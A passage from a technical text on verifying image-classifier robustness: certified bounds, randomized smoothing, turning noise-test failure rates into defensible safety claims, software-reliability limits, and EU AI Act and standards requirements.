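| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the bracket is only 1.35 points wide, so little uncertainty remains about these networks' robustness. This narrow bracket comes with lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network that served as the model had 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% under AutoAttack, both higher than the certified network's. But the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each.

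This 0% differs from the 0% that AutoAttack gives an undefended network, because AutoAttack found an actual failure for every image, while the verifier mostly ran out of time. A test report should not list an image as "not robust" when the verifier only failed to prove that it was robust.

All of these networks have only seven layers. De Palma also notes that networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit do better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so 35% is not the highest certified accuracy for that benchmark.

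### Networks with a built-in limit

CLEVER, described earlier, divides the correct class's lead by an estimate of how fast that lead can shrink. A network with a built-in limit needs no estimate, because its designer fixes in advance a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change. A perturbation of L2 size r then moves the list of scores by at most L · r in L2 distance. The lead shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2 · L · r. The proven radius is

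lead / (√2 · L).

Computing the guaranteed radius takes a single run of the network. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, a lead of 0.2 for the top class score over the second guarantees a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, which researchers often use for these networks.

Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L for an ordinary network, but it is usually too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, L is 1,024, and even a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.007. Designers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances, such as matrices that only rotate or reflect. Brau and colleagues point out that the attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so designers need to replace or modify them.

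Until recently these networks were small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 was 73.2%, or 81.7% with a larger network and computer-generated training images. At 108/255 (about 0.42, still below the conventional radius of 0.5), the larger network reached 55.8%. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter networks reached 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1.

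These figures look better than De Palma's partly because they use a different norm. An L2 radius of 36/255 on a CIFAR image covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to 0.65/255.

Proof methods can also give guaranteed bounds on the failure rate q. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and use CROWN to prove that some boxes contain only safe inputs and others only unsafe ones. Adding up the probabilities of each kind gives lower and upper bounds on q. They tested the method on small networks, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is not practical for photographs.

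### Smoothing: a certificate for a majority vote

Randomized smoothing draws random noise, like an ordinary noise test, but gives a guarantee for the worst case. The usual version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). It turns the original classifier g into a new classifier G:

G(x) = the label that g returns most often for x + η,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

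Let p be the probability that g returns label A for x + η. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of L2 size r to the image. This shifts the distribution of noisy images by δ, so images far along the direction of δ become more likely and those on the opposite side become less likely. Label A loses the most probability if g returns A for exactly the images that become relatively less likely, which lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

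For A to have probability p before the shift, this boundary must be at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The shift brings the image closer to the boundary by r, and the probability of A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is above one half, so A still wins the vote, as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is valid for any g. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or gradients.

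The tester can't know p exactly and has to estimate it:

1. Run g on a few noisy copies, such as 50, and take the most common label as A.
2. Run g on n new noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p with the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new draws because the winner of the first sample may have won partly by chance. The procedure abstains when the draws don't establish which label would win the vote. For example, if 52 of 100 draws return A, the bound is well below one half, so the procedure abstains. A product then needs a fallback, such as sending the image to a person, and certified accuracy should count abstentions as failures.

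Suppose σ is 0.25, all 100,000 draws return A, and the permitted error probability is 0.001. The lower bound solves p^100,000 = 0.001, which gives p = 0.999931. Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81, so the radius is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95. If 1% of the draws had returned another label, the radius would be about 0.57.

Taking more draws helps little, since even a million that all agree would raise the radius only from 0.95 to 1.09. A larger σ raises the limit faster, but the noise is already heavy. At σ = 0.25, its L2 size on a CIFAR image is about 14, some 15 times the certified radius. Because g has to recognise the image through this noise, developers usually train it on the same noise.

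In L-infinity, the radius of 0.95 covers perturbations only up to 4.4/255, about half the conventional radius.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56.08% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. *LipNeXt* reached 41.2% at almost the same radius with a single run, although the networks also differ in ways other than the method.

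They also propose a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one run for the certification step. In their ImageNet test, they set it to wrongly approve at most 5% of future images on average. That may be acceptable for a stream of images, but an approval no longer guarantees anything about the individual image.

### The certificate does not cover the original network

The radius applies to the vote, though it is often mistakenly credited to g. Suppose g fails in a cone like the one described earlier, with its tip 0.01 from the image. All 100,000 draws can still agree, and the radius of 0.95 is then correct for the vote, but an attacker can change g's prediction with a perturbation of about 0.01.

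The certificate therefore does not cover a product that runs g once on each image. To be covered, the product has to add the noise and take the vote every time it classifies an image.

Even then, a vote over a limited number of draws can differ from the ideal vote that defines G. In the example, label A still has a probability of at least 97% halfway to the certified radius, so a modest number of draws is enough. Near the edge of the ball, its probability may be barely above one half, so the product may abstain or return the wrong label.

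The formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p) doesn't apply to an ordinary noise test either. Its derivation depends on Gaussian noise without a cut-off, so setting p to the 1 − q from a test with uniform noise gives a meaningless radius.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate shows how far an image is from a change of label, but not whether the label is correct or whether someone has already altered the image. If an attacker pushes an image well past the decision boundary, the altered image may receive a certificate for the wrong label. They even claim that only the absence of a certificate gives users reliable information they can act on.

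If the attacker's limit is known, a certificate for an altered image can show that the attack did not change the label. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the altered image has a certificate with a radius of 0.5. The original image lies within that radius, so it has the same label. If the attack did change the label, the altered image can be certified only for a radius smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker respects the certified limit.

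Their objection is stronger when nobody can enforce the limit. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign isn't restricted to an L2 radius of 0.5, and rotating or shifting an image can take it far outside the ball. An attacker may also choose a different norm, in which the certificate covers much less. However strong the guarantee is inside the ball, it doesn't apply to attacks outside it.

Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii can guide an attacker, since they reveal where no failure exists. As a simple precaution, they recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

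Defenders of certification can reply that partial protection is still useful, and that a proof rules out attacks nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues agree but worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other security measures. Their criticism is mainly about how people describe certificates. Stating the norm, the radius, the classifier and the share of images covered addresses most of it, but the certificate still doesn't cover attacks outside the ball.

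### The four checks compared

| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise sampling | A noise distribution and the classifier's labels | The failure rate q is below a bound for that noise, at a stated confidence | If the failing draw is in the ball, the classifier is not worst-case robust at that image | 299 predictions to show q below 1%, about 3 million for one in a million |
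| Attack | A norm, a radius and usually gradients | Only that this search found no failure | The classifier is not worst-case robust at that image | Dozens of gradient calculations for PGD, thousands of predictions for AutoAttack |
| Proof | The network's full design and weights | No perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, apart from possible rounding effects | A counterexample is conclusive, but "unknown" or a timeout establishes nothing | One run for a Lipschitz network, up to 600 seconds in De Palma's tests |
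| Smoothing | Gaussian noise, labels and a product that takes the vote | No perturbation within the L2 radius changes the ideal vote, except with a stated error probability | Only that the draws did not support a certificate at the required radius | 2,000 to 100,000 predictions, plus a new vote for every image in service |

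## Turning a measured failure rate into a safety claim

A noise test counts a classifier's errors on a sample of images and perturbations. Testers often summarise the result as "robust to noise up to 8/255", which some readers will take to mean that no perturbation of that size changes any prediction. For the data to support a safety claim, the claim has to describe the test exactly and give a reason for each step from the tested images and noise to those expected when the product is used.

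### Rewriting a loose claim

PRBench's ResNet-18 with standard training can serve as an example. A full record of its noise test on CIFAR-10 would contain these entries:

| Part of the claim | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One file of weights and the software that runs it | Someone applies the result to a retrained or compressed network |
| Images | The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images | Someone assumes that the result covers their own camera |
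| Norm and radius | L-infinity, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Nobody can tell how large the noise was |
| Noise distribution | Uniform within the ball | Gaussian noise at the same radius causes 63% more errors |
| Draws | 100 for each image that the network labels correctly without noise | Nobody can calculate the uncertainty |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided | A point estimate passes for a limit |
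| Failure | A wrong label, before or after adding noise | Images that were wrong from the start disappear from the count |

The network mislabels 5.15% of the images without noise. On the rest, it fails on 2.36% of the noisy copies, which brings the total to 7.4%. If the test images are a random sample from some larger population, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.2 percentage points. That margin depends on the number of images, not on the draws per image. The data therefore support this claim:

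> This version of the network has at most an 8.7% probability (95% confidence) of mislabeling a random image, before or after noise is added. The image is drawn from the population that the CIFAR-10 test set represents, and the noise is uniform within an L-infinity radius of 0.03. The claim does not cover deliberately chosen perturbations, and for every image, AutoAttack found one that causes a wrong label at about the same radius.

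The new wording omits the word "robust", which readers could still mistake for a worst-case property. It also gives the radius as 0.03 rather than 8/255, which is about 0.0314 and larger than the radius tested.

A manufacturer may care about only some errors. For a machine that sorts bottles, confusing two shades of green glass may be harmless, but sending a bottle of solvent to the food line is dangerous. The tester can leave harmless errors out of the count, but has to define which errors are dangerous before seeing the results.

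The model version matters most after a failed test. If the developers add the failing images to the training set and retrain, the old counts don't apply to the new network. Retesting on the same images would underestimate its failure rate, since it has now been trained on the ones that failed, so the new version needs new test images.

### From the tested images to new ones

A tester can bound the mean failure rate over a whole population of images by drawing images from it at random, adding one random perturbation to each, counting the wrong labels and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound. If 2,995 images produce no wrong label, the mean failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This method works for any classifier and any noise that a program can generate. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, presented at a 2023 workshop of the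 machine learning conference ICML, offers formal guarantees on the same kind of probability, taken over a random input and a random perturbation. The guarantees use either sampling alone or sampling combined with methods that check single images.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call one minus this mean failure rate "tower robustness", after the tower law of probability. The law justifies averaging in two stages, first over the noise around each image and then over the images. They bound the quantity less directly. For each image, an exact binomial test decides whether the failure rate q is at most a tolerance κ, with an error probability α. If a share P of the images passes, they give the lower bound

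(1 − κ) · (P − α) / (1 + α).

Even a perfect classifier gets a lower bound of only 73.6% when κ and α are both at their default of 0.1, and 97.0% when both are 0.01. A direct count of 10,000 images without a wrong label gives a much higher lower bound of 99.97%. Part of this gap comes from a sign error in the derivation of the published bound, whose denominator should be 1 − α. The error leaves the bound valid but looser than necessary. The bound also assumes that P is known, so a tester who estimates P from 10,000 images has to add a sampling margin.

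The two-stage method has the practical advantage that it can combine proofs with noise tests. An image proven robust in the worst case counts as having no failures, so only the remaining images need noise tests.

On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Mu and Lim report the highest lower bound on tower robustness, over 90.6%, for a network trained with CVaR. A network trained with PGD came second at slightly above 80%. Mu and Lim wrongly describe their bound as a guarantee of adversarial robustness, since tower robustness is an average over random noise. PRBench's CVaR network had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack.

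A guarantee about the nearest failure needs a stronger check on each image. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw random images from the population.
2. For each one, record the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest changed prediction, as measured by an attack or a proof tool.
3. For any confidence level κ, find the smallest distance among the images with at least that confidence, and call it ρ.

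A new image with confidence of at least κ then has a probability of at most β/p of being closer than ρ to a failure. Here β is an upper bound on the share of all images that have confidence of at least κ and are closer than ρ to a failure, and p is a lower bound on the share of all images that have confidence of at least κ. The guarantee holds for every κ simultaneously, so a user can choose the threshold after the test. This suits a product that hands uncertain images to a person.

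With β = 0.01%, p = 1% and an error probability of 1%, the procedure needs 989,534 images and limits the share of exceptions to 1%. With β = 0.25% and p = 5%, it needs 31,635 images and limits the share to 5%. These numbers don't depend on image or network size, because the calculation uses only the two values recorded for each image.

Covering all thresholds at once takes many images. If the tester instead fixes κ and ρ in advance, 459 sufficiently confident images with no failures are enough to limit the exceptions to 1% at 99% confidence. Finding those 459 takes about 46,000 images if only 1% of images are that confident, and about 510 if 90% are.

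The conclusion also depends on the check. If the check is a proof tool, no failure exists within distance ρ. If it is an attack, the guarantee only limits how often that attack will find a failure closer than ρ on new images, and a better attack may find more. Both checks test whether predictions stay the same, so a confident wrong label can pass.

The largest doubt concerns the sample. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues produced their 989,534 by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. They acknowledge that this only imitates the real distribution, and give a correction for it. If Λ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, the limit on exceptions becomes

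(β + Λ) / (p − Λ).

For the larger sample, a Λ of 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to 12%. A Λ of 0.5% raises it above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A tester would need to know the real distribution very well to show that Λ is that small.

The bounds held up better in the experiments than this correction suggests. Results on 10,000 unseen test images agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs across 40 networks. The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, more than expected from an error probability of 1%, though some may be due to chance in the test sample. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the 19 to particular splits of the data, and count 5 unexplained cases in the 180 runs on other splits.

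Another way to get enough images is to generate them. *GREAT Score* (2023) averages a robustness score over images from a generative model, and gives a sample size of

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / t²

for an error of at most t with probability 1 − δ, where e is 2.718. At 95% confidence, this is about 128,000 images for an error of 0.05 and 3.2 million for 0.01. A generator can easily supply them, but the guarantee then applies to the generator's images.

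Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, also generate their inputs, using a program in which experts can specify what makes an image a valid example of its class. Instead of one number, they report a curve that gives, for every tolerance t, the share of images whose failure rate is at most t. The curve distinguishes the two classifiers in the chapter on sampling, which both had a mean failure rate of 1%. For the classifier that fails 1% of the time on every image, the curve stays at zero until t reaches 1% and then jumps to 100%. For the one that always fails on one image in 100 and never on the others, it starts at 99%.

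To compute the curve, they need a failure rate for every image, but running multilevel splitting on every image would take too long. So they estimate most of the rates by fitting a normal distribution to the classifier's margins, and use splitting to calibrate the results. The sampling guarantee does not cover errors in this fit, so the part of the curve at very small t is less certain than the rest.

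### From the assumed noise to the real noise

A failure rate measured under uniform noise does not, in general, limit the failure rate under other noise, even noise that seems almost identical. For example, if the radius of uniform L-infinity noise in 3,072 dimensions grows by 5%, from 0.03 to 0.0315, a draw has a probability of only about 10^-65 of falling within the original radius. A classifier could in principle be right on almost all draws at the smaller radius and wrong on almost all draws at the larger one. Real networks change more gradually, but the tester has to show this by testing.

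*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces the assumed distribution with the worst one from a set:

NPPR(x) = the minimum of P( g(x + δ) = y ) over all noise distributions in the set.

What NPPR measures depends on which noise distributions are in the set. If the set contains every distribution inside the norm ball, it includes one that always returns the same harmful perturbation, so NPPR becomes worst-case robustness. NPPR is ordinary probabilistic robustness if the set contains only uniform noise.

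The method trains a small network to find a harmful noise distribution by controlling a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. It draws coarse patterns from the mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image, and limits them to the allowed radius. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the correct class's lead as much as possible. The method then draws fresh noise from the trained mixture and counts the classifier's errors on test images.

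These are the results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, among images that it labels correctly without noise:

| Noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, the same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on the correct label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
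| PGD attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At 8/255, the most harmful learned distribution causes about 19 times as many errors as uniform noise. But that distribution depends on the image's correct label, which a camera has no access to, so a camera could not produce this noise. The 91.10% for a single distribution is more relevant to a fixed source of interference, such as a pattern from the camera's electronics.

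The "conservative" estimates can still overstate robustness. Distributions that may depend on the image include all the fixed ones, so their true minimum score cannot be higher than the minimum for fixed distributions. Yet the measured score is 95.01% for image-dependent distributions and 91.10% for fixed ones. The training therefore failed to find the worst image-dependent distribution, and a better search could lower the scores further. Each score is an upper limit on NPPR, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

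For a particular product, a smaller set of noise distributions makes more sense. An engineer can photograph a fixed scene many times and subtract the average picture from each photo, which leaves the camera's noise. Repeating this at several temperatures and light levels gives a range of noise distributions. The tester can then run the noise test with each distribution and base the claim on the worst result. The claim will cover only those temperatures and light levels, but it will be based on noise measured at each of them.

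### Weighting images by expected use

An operational profile is a list of the conditions a product will meet, with the share of its use that falls under each. If condition i has a share wᵢ and a mean failure rate qᵢ, the failure rate in service is

q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_kq_k.

Here is an invented profile for a number-plate camera:

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
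| Day, dry | 80% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Night, dry | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Rain | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | | 0.123% |

A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give a failure rate of 0.70%, and one photographed only on dry days would give 0.01%. Even if both tests were carried out perfectly, each result would differ from this camera's actual failure rate by a factor of more than five.

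Rain accounts for 5% of the use but 80% of the errors, so the tester should focus most of the effort there. The tester can do this without distorting the overall failure rate by sampling each condition separately and combining the results with the formula. The claim should also state the profile. If the same camera moves to a town where it rains 10% of the time, its failure rate rises to about 0.22%, even though the classifier and the noise are the same.

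### From frames to hours

Safety requirements usually limit failures per hour. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a classifier with a failure rate of 10^-3 per frame makes 108 errors an hour.

The same calculation can convert an hourly safety target into a per-frame limit. A common target is fewer than 10^-7 dangerous failures an hour, the limit for the second-strictest level in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Dividing by 108,000 frames an hour gives a limit of 9.3 × 10^-13 failures per frame. By the rule of three, a test needs about 3.2 trillion draws without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit. At 1,000 predictions a second, that takes 103 years.

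A large computing centre could do it in days. The images are the harder problem, because the target applies to every scene the camera will record. With 10,000 test images and no failures, the strongest possible claim is a mean failure rate of at most 0.03%, or about 32 wrong frames an hour, however many draws the tester takes on each image. Errors on images without noise count too, and the ResNet-18 in the first example would make more than 5,500 of them an hour.

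The calculation assumes that every wrong frame is a dangerous failure and that frames are independent. Dropping only the first assumption can produce a very misleading result. Suppose the machine reacts only after five wrong frames in a row, and q is 10^-3. If frames are independent, such a run occurs about once in 10^10 hours. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so an error tends to persist. If a wrong frame is followed by another wrong one 90% of the time, the same classifier with the same q produces such a run about seven times an hour.

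A noise test on single photographs cannot measure whether errors persist from one frame to the next. The tester needs video from the real camera and should count runs of consecutive errors directly.

### The old argument about software testing

Software engineers met the same problem long before anyone tested neural networks for it. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, converted a reliability target into a failure probability per input with

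p = −ln(1 − P) / (K · t),

where P is the permitted probability of failure during a mission of length t, and K is the number of inputs per unit of time. For P = 10^-9, a ten-hour flight and ten inputs a second, p is 2.78 × 10^-15. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so one copy on test would run for 1.14 million years before its first expected failure. With 10,000 copies the wait is still 114 years.

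They also considered repairing the program after each failure and extrapolating its improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed successive bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. Retraining a classifier on its failures has the same problem, because each improvement makes the next failure harder to find.

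Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, placing many such requirements near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of less than 10^-9 failures per hour or per cycle had prompted the earlier paper. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

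Noise tests avoid some of the obstacles. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated testing would help, partly because someone has to decide whether each output is correct. A noise test takes the correct label from the original image, and a graphics processor can check thousands of noisy copies at once. But the argument still applies in full to labelled images, which are much slower to collect. One camera would need about 3,400 years to film 3.2 trillion frames.

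### Sharing the burden

The usual reply is that a classifier does not have to meet the whole target alone. Suppose a wrong label can open a valve, but a separate pressure switch keeps the valve shut whenever opening it would be dangerous. The switch fails on one in 100,000 demands. To keep the rate of dangerous events below 10^-7 per hour, the classifier must average fewer than one error per 100 hours. By the rule of three, 300 hours of representative operation without an error would show this at 95% confidence. Without the switch, it would take 30 million hours.

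This depends on the switch and the classifier failing independently. A pressure switch does not use the camera, so noise, darkness and dirt on the lens can't disable both. The switch's manufacturer can also measure its failure rate using standard methods.

A second classifier gives much weaker protection than it would if the two failed independently. If two networks each fail on one frame in a million, independence would give a joint failure rate of 10^-12, which meets the target. But both networks see the same image, and perturbations that fool one network often fool others. If the second network fails on 1% of the first one's errors, the joint rate is 10^-8, 10,000 times higher. Butler and Finelli made this objection to redundant versions of ordinary software. Engineers would have to assume that the versions fail independently, because confirming independence at such low rates takes as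 much testing as confirming the original claim.

Monitoring adds evidence after release. If 100 machines run continuously for a year without a dangerous error, the rate of such errors is below about 3.4 × 10^-6 an hour at 95% confidence. A manufacturer can begin with a few supervised machines and remove restrictions as the hours accumulate. The machines can also measure their own noise, and stop or call an operator when it exceeds the tested level.

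Evidence from earlier products can also help, but it has to rule out the failure rates that testing can't. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is 10^-7 per hour, and think it is 10^-3 per hour otherwise. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the worse rate drops from 10% to about 5 in a million. If the worse rate is instead 10^-5 per hour, the same test only lowers its probability from 10% to 9.1%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from what the engineers believed before the test.

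In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing life-critical systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For an image classifier, that means choosing the pressure switch first and then deriving a failure rate that the available images can support.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The article treats resilience to errors and faults separately from protection against attacks, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks. A noise test is therefore evidence only of resilience to errors and faults. The article also lists redundancy, including backup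 and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness.

The EU postponed these duties in its 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 15 does not specify a norm, radius, noise distribution or number of draws. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this kind of technical detail. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the Act, and their slow progress was a main reason for the postponement. An assessor should check the current list in the Journal before relying on any of these standards.

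The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as the interval bounds in the previous section. Both leave the choice of norm, radius and acceptable result to the user. ISO has also begun a third part on statistical methods, which is closest to noise testing.

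IEC 61508 is older and covers software in general. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software for its strictest level, SIL 4. For continuous operation, SIL 4 requires fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures an hour. Another part of the standard includes a warning that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A manufacturer who cites the recommendation should therefore show how much of the target the tests cover and what other evidence covers the rest.
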